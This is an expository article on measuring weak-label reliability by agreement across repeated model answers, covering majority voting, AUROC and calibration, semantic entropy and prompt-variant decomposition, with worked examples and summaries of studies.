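# Agreement across repeated answers as a measure of weak-label reliability

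## Weak supervisors, weak labels and the idea of asking again

Machine-learning models learn many tasks from examples that pair an input with a label, the answer the model should give. The labels usually come from people or programs that do the task better than the model being trained. In weak-to-strong training, a weak supervisor, which may be a small model or a person, instead labels the data for a stronger model, called the student. Each answer the supervisor gives is a weak label, whether or not it is correct. Some weak labels are wrong, and in the cases that motivate the research, there are no true answers to check them against. One proposed remedy is to ask the supervisor the same question several times and measure how much its answers agree.

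The setting comes from research on AI systems that may become more capable than the people overseeing them. Developers train chat models partly on human ratings. People compare outputs, and training reinforces the kind they prefer. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that this depends on raters who can tell good output from bad. Nobody can read a million lines of intricate code and reliably judge whether it is safe. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, could not experiment on superhuman models, so they studied an analogy, with a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

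They first made a weak supervisor by finetuning a small model on true labels for half of a dataset. The supervisor's predictions on the other half became the weak labels, and they finetuned a much larger model on these, errors included. They did this for 22 language datasets recast as yes-or-no questions, for chess puzzles, and for the human preference data behind ChatGPT. In the chess puzzles, the weak label was the supervisor's most likely first move. For comparison, they also trained the large model on true labels, and they scored every model against true answers on test items.

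The students usually did better than their supervisors. On the language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically closed about half of the gap between that supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on true labels. Researchers call this share the performance gap recovered. It was only about a tenth on the preference data. Burns and colleagues favour the explanation that a strong model already has most of the relevant knowledge from pretraining, and that weak labels merely draw it out.

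Wrong labels still harm the student. If a supervisor is right on 70% of items and the student gives the same answer as the supervisor on 80%, the two must share a wrong answer on at least 10%. Burns and colleagues found that students often agreed with their supervisors on more items than the supervisors got right. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy on true labels peaked would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding that peak requires the true labels.

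The errors are also systematic. A small model fails on particular kinds of item because it lacks the ability they require, and a capable student can learn that pattern. Random errors would be spread evenly over the data and tend to cancel out. The researchers could look up which labels were wrong in the experiment, but this would be impossible in the situation it represents, since anyone with a better judge than the supervisor would use that judge as the supervisor.

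That leaves the supervisor's own behaviour, which can reveal only so much. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows this limit algebraically for several supervisors and a student with a linear learning rule. Each supervisor's output is the true target plus an error. Adding a function to the target and subtracting it from every error leaves all the outputs unchanged, so disagreement among the supervisors carries no information about an error they share. The same algebra holds for several answers from one supervisor, so asking again can expose inconsistency but not an error that every answer repeats.

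Variation in a supervisor's answers may still indicate how reliable they are. A supervisor that answers "12" nine times out of ten on one sum, but gives six different numbers in ten tries on another, has probably done better on the first. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, applied this idea to weak-to-strong training. They put each question to the supervisor in several versions, reordering the answer options or changing the wording, and counted how often each answer came back. On all four of their datasets, which covered commonsense, general knowledge, ethics and school mathematics, the share of correct weak labels fell steadily as the answers became more scattered. The method uses only the answers, so in principle it also works with human labellers, but Guo and Yang caution that human labels are subjective and vary from person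 to person, which their scores may not fully account for. They also note that repeated queries take extra computation, and that the method may be ineffective when the supervisor is consistently wrong.

### Choosing a label and scoring a label

Ten answers to one question can be used both to choose a label and to score it. Voting chooses the most common answer as the label, and this is called the majority answer even if it came up fewer than five times. The score is the share of the ten answers that match the majority answer. This share, called the agreement, is treated as a sign of how far to trust the label. Scoring doesn't change the label, but it determines whether the student trains on it, or with what weight. A procedure can choose labels well and score them badly, or the reverse.

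The arithmetic of voting is simple for a yes-or-no label. Let *p* be the chance that a single answer is right, and suppose that the answers are independent. A majority among an odd number *k* of answers is then right with probability

$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}.$$

With *p* = 0.7, a majority vote over three answers raises the chance of a correct label to 0.78, and a vote over nine raises it to 0.90. With *p* = 0.3, the same votes lower it to 0.22 and 0.10. Voting therefore helps when the supervisor is usually right and hurts when it is usually wrong. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports both effects for a language model that checked coding work against a list of criteria. The model was right less than half the time on about a fifth of the criteria, and on those the share of correct verdicts fell from 10.5% with one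 vote to 2.4% with seven. (The 0.0% reported at nine votes is true by construction, since the same nine runs sorted the criteria into groups.) When a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes if no wrong answer gets more.

So voting improves a set of labels on average whenever it gains more on questions of the first sort than it loses on the others. This can happen even when the agreement score is uninformative, and *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) reports such a case. Bahuguna drew 64 answers from each of two small models on each of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options. For Llama-3-8B, voting raised accuracy from 27.3% to 31.3%. But the majority answer was correct only 28.6% of the time on questions where at least three quarters of the answers agreed, against 30.4% where fewer than half agreed, so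 keeping only the high-agreement labels would have gained nothing. The evidence is thin, because the high-agreement group holds 35 questions and the model was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The other model, Qwen2.5-7B, gained less from voting (34.2% to 36.9%), but its high-agreement labels were clearly better than the rest, at 52.5% correct.

Filtering by agreement can also raise accuracy more than voting does. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four language models as agents that search documents to answer questions, ten times on each of 200 questions. A vote over three runs added between 0.1 and 2.0 percentage points of accuracy. Keeping only the questions on which all three runs agreed helped three of the four models far more. Their accuracy on the kept questions was 87 to 88%, which is 6 to 14 points above a single run, though only 54 to 62% of questions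 remained. The fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro, was barely more accurate on the kept questions than on the full set. Mehta attributes the small gain from voting to early wrong steps that commit an agent to a wrong path, so that the errors recur from run to run. The larger gain from filtering does not mean that it is better at correcting labels, because it corrects none and leaves roughly four questions in ten unlabeled.

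A study that reports only the accuracy of the vote does not show how well agreement measures the reliability of a label. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports the accuracy of the most frequent of eight answers and, separately, the share of questions on which all eight answers were identical and the accuracy on those questions.

### Testing a score against true labels

Researchers test whether agreement is a good guide to reliability by using a dataset with true labels. They hide the labels while the supervisor answers, then use them to check its answers. The table below illustrates this with ten invented items, each of which supervisor A has answered 100 times. The items are listed in order of agreement, and the last two columns show the result of keeping every item down to that row and dropping the rest. Supervisor B gives the same majority answers but gives them more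 consistently.

| Item | Agreement, supervisor A | Agreement, supervisor B | Majority answer | Coverage | Error rate among kept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | correct | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.99 | correct | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.98 | wrong | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.97 | correct | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.96 | correct | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.95 | correct | 60% | 17% |
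| 7 | 0.60 | 0.94 | wrong | 70% | 29% |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.93 | correct | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.92 | wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.91 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random correct label has a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Six correct and four wrong labels make 24 pairs. The correct label has the higher agreement in 19 of them. In the other five, the wrong label ranks higher; item 3 outranks four correct labels and item 7 outranks one. The AUROC is therefore 19/24, or 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering.

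Rank correlation measures nearly the same thing. Spearman's version replaces each agreement value and each outcome with its rank, giving tied outcomes their average rank, and computes the ordinary correlation between the two lists. Here it is 0.50. Correctness takes only two values, so ties are unavoidable, and even a perfect ordering of these ten items would reach only 0.85. A modest coefficient therefore counts less against the agreement measure than it would if both quantities were continuous.

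Calibration error concerns the size of the score, not its order. A score is calibrated if labels with an agreement of about 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. The usual estimate sorts the items into bins, takes the gap between average score and share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of items:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{share correct}_b - \text{mean agreement}_b\,\bigr|.$$

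For supervisor A, items 1 to 4 average 0.925 in agreement and 75% correct, items 5 to 8 average 0.65 and are also 75% correct, and items 9 and 10 average 0.425 with none correct. The average gap between agreement and accuracy, weighted by the number of items in each group, is about 0.20. Agreement is not calibrated by design. On a question with four options, the most frequent answer always has at least a quarter of the votes, so the score cannot fall to zero however little the supervisor knows. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) therefore treats agreement as a score that people use as confidence and that needs an audit, without claiming that it is a probability.

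The last two columns of the table trace error rate against coverage, the share of items kept. For a threshold τ and an agreement score *s*, the error rate is

$$R(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of wrong labels with } s \ge \tau}{\text{number of labels with } s \ge \tau}.$$

The error rate may not fall smoothly as the threshold rises. Keeping the top six items gives 17% errors, but keeping only the top three gives 33%, because one confident mistake is a larger share of a smaller set. AUROC averages over all pairs, so it can hide a mistake near the top of the ranking, where a strict filter cuts.

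Supervisor B's scores put the items in the same order as A's, so AUROC, rank correlation and the curve of error against coverage are identical. Keeping the half of the labels with the highest agreement selects items 1 to 5 under either supervisor, with one error in five. But a rule that accepts every label with agreement of at least 0.9 accepts three labels under A, one of them wrong, and all ten under B, four of them wrong. This problem shows up partly in B's calibration error, which is about 0.36, but not in its AUROC.

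A change in the data does the same harm even if the supervisor's scores don't change. Suppose a harder dataset has three copies of every wrong item in the table and one of every correct item. Correct labels still score higher than wrong ones in the same proportion of pairs, so AUROC remains 0.79. Keeping the top half still helps, since it cuts the error rate from 67% to 44%. However, the labels above A's threshold of 0.9 are now 60% wrong instead of 33%. The order of the labels is enough to rank them, but guaranteeing that those above a fixed threshold are good enough requires true labels, to measure the error rate above that threshold for that supervisor on that kind of data.

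Measurements on real models support this. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) scored weak labels with a small network that reads the supervisor's internal activations, rather than by agreement, and tested the scores in the same way. On two sets of mathematics problems, each with a different supervisor, the AUROC was almost equal, at 0.83 and 0.84, but 69% of the labels that the filter kept were correct in one case and 95% in the other. The cleaner set had the slightly larger calibration error, 0.14 against 0.11, so an average over all labels cannot replace counting errors among the labels that the student will train on.

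## Repeated sampling: vote shares and semantic entropy

The simplest way to get repeated answers from a language model is to send it the same prompt several times. The model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. In principle it returns the same text on every run, so its answers agree perfectly even when they are wrong. Sampling instead draws each token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how often less probable tokens are drawn. At temperature zero, sampling is the same as greedy decoding, and above zero, two runs can give different answers.

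### Voting on sampled answers

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, turned this variation into a method. They first show the model a few worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning before it answers. They then sample *k* solutions to the same question at a non-zero temperature. A small program extracts the final answer from each solution; for arithmetic, it takes the first number after the words "The answer is". The last step ignores the reasoning and counts the answers. For extracted answers $a_1, \dots, a_k$, the majority answer and its agreement are

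$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a), \qquad s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}(a_i = \hat a),$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

In one example from Wang and colleagues, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, the model PaLM-540B subtracted only the first stretch and answered 40. Two sampled solutions gave the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both stretches from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. The researchers hypothesize that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer even when they differ, whereas mistaken ones are less likely to reach the same wrong answer.

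With 40 samples per question, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. UL2-20B rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the whole solution, adjusted for length, but PaLM-540B's accuracy was no better, at 74.1%. The model gave nearly the same probability to all its solutions, right or wrong, so these probabilities, unlike the vote counts, did little to identify correct answers.

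In the same paper, Wang and colleagues noted in passing that agreement could serve as a reliability score. On GSM8K, they found that the share of samples matching the majority answer was "highly correlated with accuracy", and they suggested treating a low share as a sign that the model is unsure. They showed this in a plot for that one dataset. The plot doesn't establish how many errors remain among the answers with high agreement, which someone filtering weak labels needs to know.

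### What the vote share estimates

A reasoned answer has a definite probability under the model, but nobody can read it off, because the model can reach the same answer through a vast number of different reasoning texts. If *x* is the prompt and *r* a reasoning text, the probability of answer *a* is a sum over all of them:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r, a \mid x).$$

The share of samples that end in *a* estimates this sum. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes voting as a Monte Carlo estimate (one made by random sampling) of the "true answer distribution". Here "true" refers to the model's own distribution of answers, which the paper approximates with a large number of samples, and does not mean that the answers are correct.

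So agreement estimates the probability that the model gives to its most likely answer. Call that probability *p*. The standard error of a share of *k* samples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}},$$

which for *p* = 0.7 is 0.14 with ten samples and 0.07 with forty. Ten samples therefore cannot reliably separate an item at 0.7 from one at 0.8, and halving the error takes four times as many. The score also leans upward when the model has no clear preference, since the majority answer is by definition the one that did best in the sample. For a yes-or-no question on which the model is split exactly evenly, the average agreement over 11 samples is 0.62, not 0.50.

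Runs of one model on one prompt are independent draws, so the majority-vote formula given earlier applies exactly to any single yes-or-no item. (It applies less well to people, who may remember their first answer.) With 11 samples, the majority answer is correct about 75% of the time if each sample is correct with probability 0.6, and about 25% of the time if that probability is 0.4. With 101 samples, the figures become 98% and 2%. More samples make the vote converge on the model's most frequent answer, and whether that answer is right depends on the model. Mathematical guarantees about voting likewise cover how well the vote recovers this answer, not whether it is correct. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) summarises work by Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), who derived bounds on how reliable this recovery is with a limited number of samples.

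The two items in this example also produce the same agreement scores. The correct answer has probability 0.6 on one item and 0.4 on the other, but each item has one answer at 0.6 and one at 0.4, so a 9–2 split is equally likely on both. A 9–2 split is good evidence of which answer the model prefers. The odds that the winner is the preferred answer are 1.5 to the power of 7, or about 17 to 1, compared with 1.5 to 1 for a 6–5 split. But if a dataset holds equal numbers of the two kinds of item, majority answers with a 9–2 split are correct half the time. Agreement can identify good labels only if the model tends to have stronger preferences on the questions it gets right, and taking more samples does not create that tendency. This condition can fail badly. In Bahuguna's results with small models, voting made the label worse on most of the hard science problems, even though average accuracy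 rose.

### Settings that change the score

Temperature changes the label probabilities that the vote shares estimate. For a one-token label, sampling at temperature *T* raises each probability to the power of 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one. A yes-or-no label with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1 has 0.69 and 0.31 at temperature 0.5, and 0.55 and 0.45 at temperature 2. The more likely label stays the same, but the expected agreement falls as temperature rises, so an agreement threshold chosen at one temperature has a different meaning at another.

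When the model reasons first, temperature can also change the majority answer. Suppose a model starts its solution in one of three ways, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first always leads to a wrong answer, and the other two lead to the same correct one. At temperature 1, the correct answer gets 60% of the votes on average. If temperature affects only this first choice, the correct answer's share falls to 53% at temperature 0.5 and 43% at 0.3, where the vote tends to return the wrong answer, as greedy decoding does. Wang and colleagues, who sampled at 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model, found that the accuracy of the vote on GSM8K held up across a range of settings. This suggests that the labels are fairly robust to temperature, though the vote shares can still change.

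Many systems also discard improbable tokens before sampling. Nucleus sampling, a common rule, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 0.9. If "yes" alone has a probability of 0.93, the model never answers "no" under this rule, and the agreement is always 1. Reported agreement is therefore hard to interpret without the sampling settings.

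A tie leaves the majority answer undefined. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) breaks ties at random in its calculations. With yes-or-no labels, this makes a vote over ten samples exactly as accurate as a vote over nine. If each sample has a 0.6 chance of being correct, both votes are correct 73.3% of the time. The tenth sample makes the agreement score slightly more precise but doesn't make the label more accurate.

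The number of possible answers matters more. Agreement of 0.5 is the lowest possible score on a yes-or-no question and means that the model's answers are evenly split. On a question whose answer could be any number, the same score means that half the samples gave the same value. A single threshold would treat these two cases alike, so it is safer to set a separate one for each format when a dataset mixes them.

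Some samples contain no answer that the program can extract, perhaps because the reasoning ran past the length limit. Suppose that of ten samples, five end in "12", one ends in "14" and four have no answer. The agreement is 0.83 if the calculation excludes the failures and 0.50 if it counts them as disagreement. Excluding them is risky when models fail to finish on hard questions, because this raises the score on those questions. The program must also treat "12", "12.0" and "twelve" as the same answer, or it will understate agreement.

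### When sampling adds nothing

If the label is a single token and the model gives it without reasoning first, repeated sampling is unnecessary, because the model computes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" before it samples an answer. At temperature 1, with no tokens discarded, the share of "yes" among many samples converges on the computed probability of "yes". One run gives that probability exactly, while an estimate from ten samples can easily be off by 0.15. The small supervisor models that Burns and colleagues finetuned on yes-or-no questions work this way, so resampling them would add nothing to the probabilities they already produce.

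Sampling is useful when the provider hides the model's probabilities. GPT-4 did not expose them when Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. One comparison required the probability that the model would answer "yes" when asked whether a statement was true, so they asked the question ten times at temperature 1 and used the fraction of "yes" answers as the estimate.

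Repeated sampling is also useful when the model reasons before answering. The probability of the label token then depends on the reasoning before it, and once a model has argued for "yes", it may give "yes" a probability close to 1. Only repeated runs show how often other lines of reasoning lead to a different answer. Voting seems to help because the reasoning varies between runs. When Wang and colleagues had LaMDA-137B reason in equations alone instead of sentences, voting raised its accuracy on GSM8K only from 5.0% to 6.5%, compared with a rise from 17.1% to 27.7% with ordinary reasoning. They attribute the smaller gain to the shorter texts, which leave less room for variety. The lower starting accuracy may also have contributed.

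### Semantic entropy for free-form labels

Counting identical answers fails when the label is a sentence. A program that compares strings would find no agreement among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed grouping the answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are.

Kuhn and colleagues measure spread with entropy, which is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. In their example, a model gives three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If these are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the entropy is 0.94. If the first two are instead "Paris" and "It's Paris", they mean the same thing, so their probabilities add up to 0.9, and the entropy over meanings, which the paper calls semantic entropy, is only 0.33.

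The procedure first samples several answers to the question. It then groups them with a test of two-way entailment, which counts two answers as having the same meaning if each logically implies the other. A language model trained to recognise entailment applies the test. It receives the question along with each answer, because "Paris" on its own implies nothing about France. A new answer joins a group if it passes the test against one existing member, and otherwise starts its own group. Finally, the procedure computes the entropy over the groups.

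There are two versions of that last step. The likelihood-weighted version uses the probability that the model assigned to each sampled text *s*. It adds these up within each group *c*, divides by the total, and computes the entropy of the results:

$$P(c) = \frac{\sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} \sum_{s \in c'} p(s \mid x)}, \qquad SE = -\sum_c P(c) \ln P(c).$$

Longer texts have lower probabilities simply because they multiply more factors together. To compensate, Farquhar and colleagues replace $p(s \mid x)$ with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, though they note that this adjustment has little theoretical justification. The count-based version needs no probabilities at all. If $n_c$ of the *M* sampled answers fall in group *c*, it sets

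$$P(c) = \frac{n_c}{M}.$$

Suppose that ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The count-based entropy is

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 \text{ nats},$$

a nat being the unit of entropy under natural logarithms. The maximum for ten answers, all with different meanings, is 2.30. For the weighted version, suppose that the ten texts all differ in wording, and that the length-adjusted probability is 0.8 for each text in the largest group, 0.5 for each in the second and 0.4 for the last. The group totals are 5.6, 1.0 and 0.4, which become shares of 0.80, 0.14 and 0.06, and the entropy falls to 0.62 nats.

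The agreement in this example is 0.7, the share of the largest group. With only two groups, lower entropy always means higher agreement, so the two measures rank items in the same order. With more groups they can conflict. A 6–4 split has an entropy of 0.67 and a split into 7, 1, 1 and 1 has 0.94, so entropy rates the first item as more certain, while agreement rates the second higher. For deciding whether to keep the majority answer as a label, agreement may be the better measure in this case, because four of the ten answers to the first item agree on a single alternative, while the three minority answers to the second are all different.

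Kuhn and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-30B, an openly available language model, with ten answers per question. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a supplied passage. Counting only the number of distinct meanings gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, that number averaged 1.9 when the model was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. They got the best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5 and explained this as a compromise, since raising the temperature makes answers more varied but less accurate.

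Farquhar and colleagues ran a larger test on five datasets of free-form questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real search queries and simple mathematics, with 400 test questions from each. To make the questions harder, they withheld the passages that come with some of them. Six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families wrote ten answers per question at temperature 1, and GPT-3.5 judged entailment. Each model also wrote one answer at temperature 0.1, which was treated as its best attempt, and GPT-4 checked it against the reference answer. The AUROC measures how well the entropy of the ten answers predicted whether this additional answer was correct, which is close to but not the same as predicting whether a majority answer is correct.

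Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning. Showing the model its own sampled answers and asking whether its main answer was true gave 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal state gave 0.687. Semantic entropy averaged between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, and the count-based version did about as well as the weighted one. None of these baselines measures the share of answers in the largest group, so the comparison shows that grouping by meaning helps, but not whether entropy beats plain agreement once answers are grouped.

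They also applied the count-based version to biographies of 21 people that GPT-4 had written. Resampling a whole paragraph would not work, because the new text might describe the person's family where the old one described a career. Instead, they had a model split the biographies into 150 factual claims and write six questions that each claim might answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times. They computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim, then averaged it over the questions to score the claim. Of the 150 claims, 45 were false, and the scores predicted which ones better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. A supervisor's longer labels would also need to be split into claims and scored in a similar way.

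Farquhar and colleagues target errors they call confabulations. These are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When they asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, the model sometimes named the correct protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. They exclude systematic failures of reasoning, false statements made in pursuit of a reward, and errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained a misconception. They write that the method "does not guarantee factuality" because it does not help when a model's outputs are systematically bad.

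Their evaluation nevertheless counted every wrong answer, including the consistent ones. They argue that the reported AUROC is therefore a lower bound on how well the method finds confabulations. They also infer that confabulations are a main source of error, because the method outperformed the trained classifier, which could in principle learn to spot errors of any kind. This inference is weaker, since the classifier was simple and had 400 training examples per dataset, and may have done poorly for that reason alone.

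### Errors in grouping and in small samples

Semantic entropy is reliable only if the answers are grouped correctly. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. One sampled answer was "in 1998" and two were "on 1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the two-way test put them in separate groups and the method flagged a correct answer as a probable confabulation. Grouping that is too fine makes correct labels look unreliable, so a filter discards them. Grouping that is too coarse does more damage in training data, because it merges right and wrong answers and overstates agreement.

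For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues relaxed the test so that two answers matched if at least one implied the other and neither contradicted the other. This would put the BSkyB answers together, but it could also make the grouping depend on the order of the answers. "1998" would match both "1 October 1998" and "5 March 1998", which contradict each other. Because the procedure compares a new answer with only one member of each group, the two dates would share a group if "1998" came first but not if one of the dates did.

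How often such mistakes occur depends on the entailment model and the kind of answer. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that their test was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. These are short answers to factual questions, and the rates may not hold for longer labels. Refusals need a separate rule, because if a supervisor replies "unknown" ten times, all the replies mean the same thing and the entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treated uncertainty as maximal whenever more than half of GPT-4's replies contained phrases such as "not available" or "unclear".

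Even with perfect grouping, the count-based estimate is too low on average. Statistical theory predicts this, and McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) confirmed it for language models in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. A small sample tends to miss the rarer meanings, and a meaning that never appears adds nothing to the sum. If a model's real distribution over three meanings is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its entropy is 0.80 nats, but the average estimate is 0.69 from ten samples and only 0.32 from two. The shortfall is usually larger for questions with many possible meanings, so it can distort a ranking of items. It also makes scores incomparable when some items get more samples than others. McCabe and colleagues correct for it by estimating how many meanings the model could produce, including those the sample missed. They found that this estimated number was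 itself as good as or better than many leading alternatives at flagging wrong answers.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) estimates semantic entropy with a Bayesian method. The estimator starts with a prior on how many meanings the answers to a question are likely to have, learned from a few hundred other prompts without their correct answers. It then updates this prior using how often each meaning was sampled and the probability of each sampled text. The probabilities help because a meaning's probability must be at least the sum of the probabilities of the distinct texts already seen with that meaning. If one sampled answer has a probability close to 1, all other meanings together have a probability close to 0, so the entropy must be near zero.

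The Bayesian estimator helps most when samples are scarce. With two samples, the count-based estimate has only two possible values, since the answers either match or don't. On TriviaQA with the small model Llama-3.2-3B, its AUROC was 0.70 with two samples and 0.78 with five, while the Bayesian estimator reached 0.77 and 0.79. Across datasets, Ciosek and colleagues matched the performance of earlier estimators with 59% of the samples on average. Their results also support the claim that counting loses little, since the count-based and length-adjusted weighted versions were never more than about 0.01 apart in AUROC with five samples, across three models and four datasets. Substitutes such as probes, which are classifiers that predict semantic entropy from a model's internal activations, need less compute because they avoid repeated sampling once trained.

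### When every answer falls in one group

If all the sampled answers to an item mean the same thing, the agreement is 1 and the semantic entropy is 0 in both versions, so neither measure can rank such items against each other. There may be many of them, and a filter keeps them first. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined these items separately for two models, Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B, on a Chinese and an English set of factual questions. The share of wrong answers among them ranged from about 14% to 44%, depending on the model and dataset.

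Their proposal is to look at the model's logits, the raw scores that it computes for each token before it turns them into probabilities. The conversion keeps the differences between logits and discards their overall level. Two tokens with logits of 2 and 0 get probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do two tokens with logits of 12 and 10. Ma and colleagues argue that the discarded level reflects how much training the model has had on similar material, with higher logits on familiar ground. They define the energy of a token as its logit with the sign reversed, average this over the tokens of each answer, and combine the answers in a group:

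$$U(c) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{s \in c} \frac{1}{T_s} \sum_{t=1}^{T_s} -z(s_t),$$

where *n* is the number of samples, $T_s$ the number of tokens in answer *s*, and $z(s_t)$ the logit of its *t*-th token. Low energy means low uncertainty.

Across all questions, semantic energy had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.81, 0.03 to 0.06 higher than semantic entropy in each of the four comparisons. On questions whose answers all fell into one group, where semantic entropy always scores 0.5, semantic energy scored between 0.59 and 0.67. So the logits contain only a little information about which unanimous answers are wrong.

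It is also unclear whether the level of the logits is responsible. Any score related to correctness would beat a constant, and Ma and colleagues did not compare energy with the simpler average probability of the tokens in the answers. Ciosek and colleagues' estimator, which uses the probabilities of whole answers, can already distinguish between some unanimous items. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge as a theoretical weakness that the usual training objective does not fix the size of the logits, which behave like an energy only because of how training initialises and regularises the network. The method also requires access to the logits, so it cannot score a human supervisor or a model that returns only text.

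## Changing the prompt: paraphrases, option order and few-shot examples

Answers to one prompt can be unanimous because of a feature of the prompt unrelated to the question. Suppose a supervisor always picks the first of two options. Asked ten times whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, it answers "Canberra" every time. The agreement is 1, but the label is correct only because Canberra was listed first. With Sydney first, it would answer "Sydney" every time, and the agreement would still be 1. If each order is used for five of the ten samples, the answers split evenly and the agreement falls to 0.5.

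The two orders are prompt variants, versions of a prompt that should leave the correct answer unchanged. Researchers also vary the wording, the format and the solved examples before the question. When they reorder the options, they must count answers by the content of the chosen option, not its letter. Otherwise, the supervisor in the example would be counted as giving the same answer, "A", all ten times, and reordering would seem to make no difference.

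### Variation within and between prompts

Answers pooled from several variants can disagree because the supervisor is inconsistent on a single prompt, or because different prompts lead it to different answers. Entropy separates the two. If *Y* is the answer and *V* the variant, with each of *m* variants used equally often, then

$$H(Y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{v=1}^{m} H(Y \mid V = v) + I(Y; V).$$

The left side is the entropy of the pooled answers. The sum is the entropy of the answers to each prompt, averaged over prompts. Resampling a single prompt can estimate the entropy for that prompt. The last term is the mutual information between prompt and answer, which measures how much knowing the prompt reduces uncertainty about the answer. It is zero if the supervisor's answers have the same distribution under every variant, as *Uncertainty Quantification and Decomposition for LLM-based Recommendation*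 (2025) notes when applying the formula to prompts.

The table applies it to three invented supervisors, with entropies in nats.

| Supervisor | Chance of "Canberra" when listed first | Chance when listed second | Pooled entropy | Average within prompts | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Guesses at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
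| Leans towards Canberra and towards the first option | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

Resampling one prompt would reveal the guesser but not the supervisor that always picks the first option. The supervisor with both leanings is probably the most realistic of the three. If Canberra is listed first, this supervisor's samples give the correct label with agreement of about 0.95, and if Sydney is first, they give the wrong label with agreement of about 0.70. Using both orders equally gives Canberra about 63% of the votes, so varying the prompt can change the label as well as its score.

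*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) reports a case similar to the invented one. It tested a decision model called Laya on questions about social stereotypes. On one item, Laya chose option A with a probability of 0.83 when A was "poor people" and 0.84 when A was "rich people". Samples from either order alone would have shown agreement above 0.8, but neither answer could get much more than half the votes when both orders were combined.

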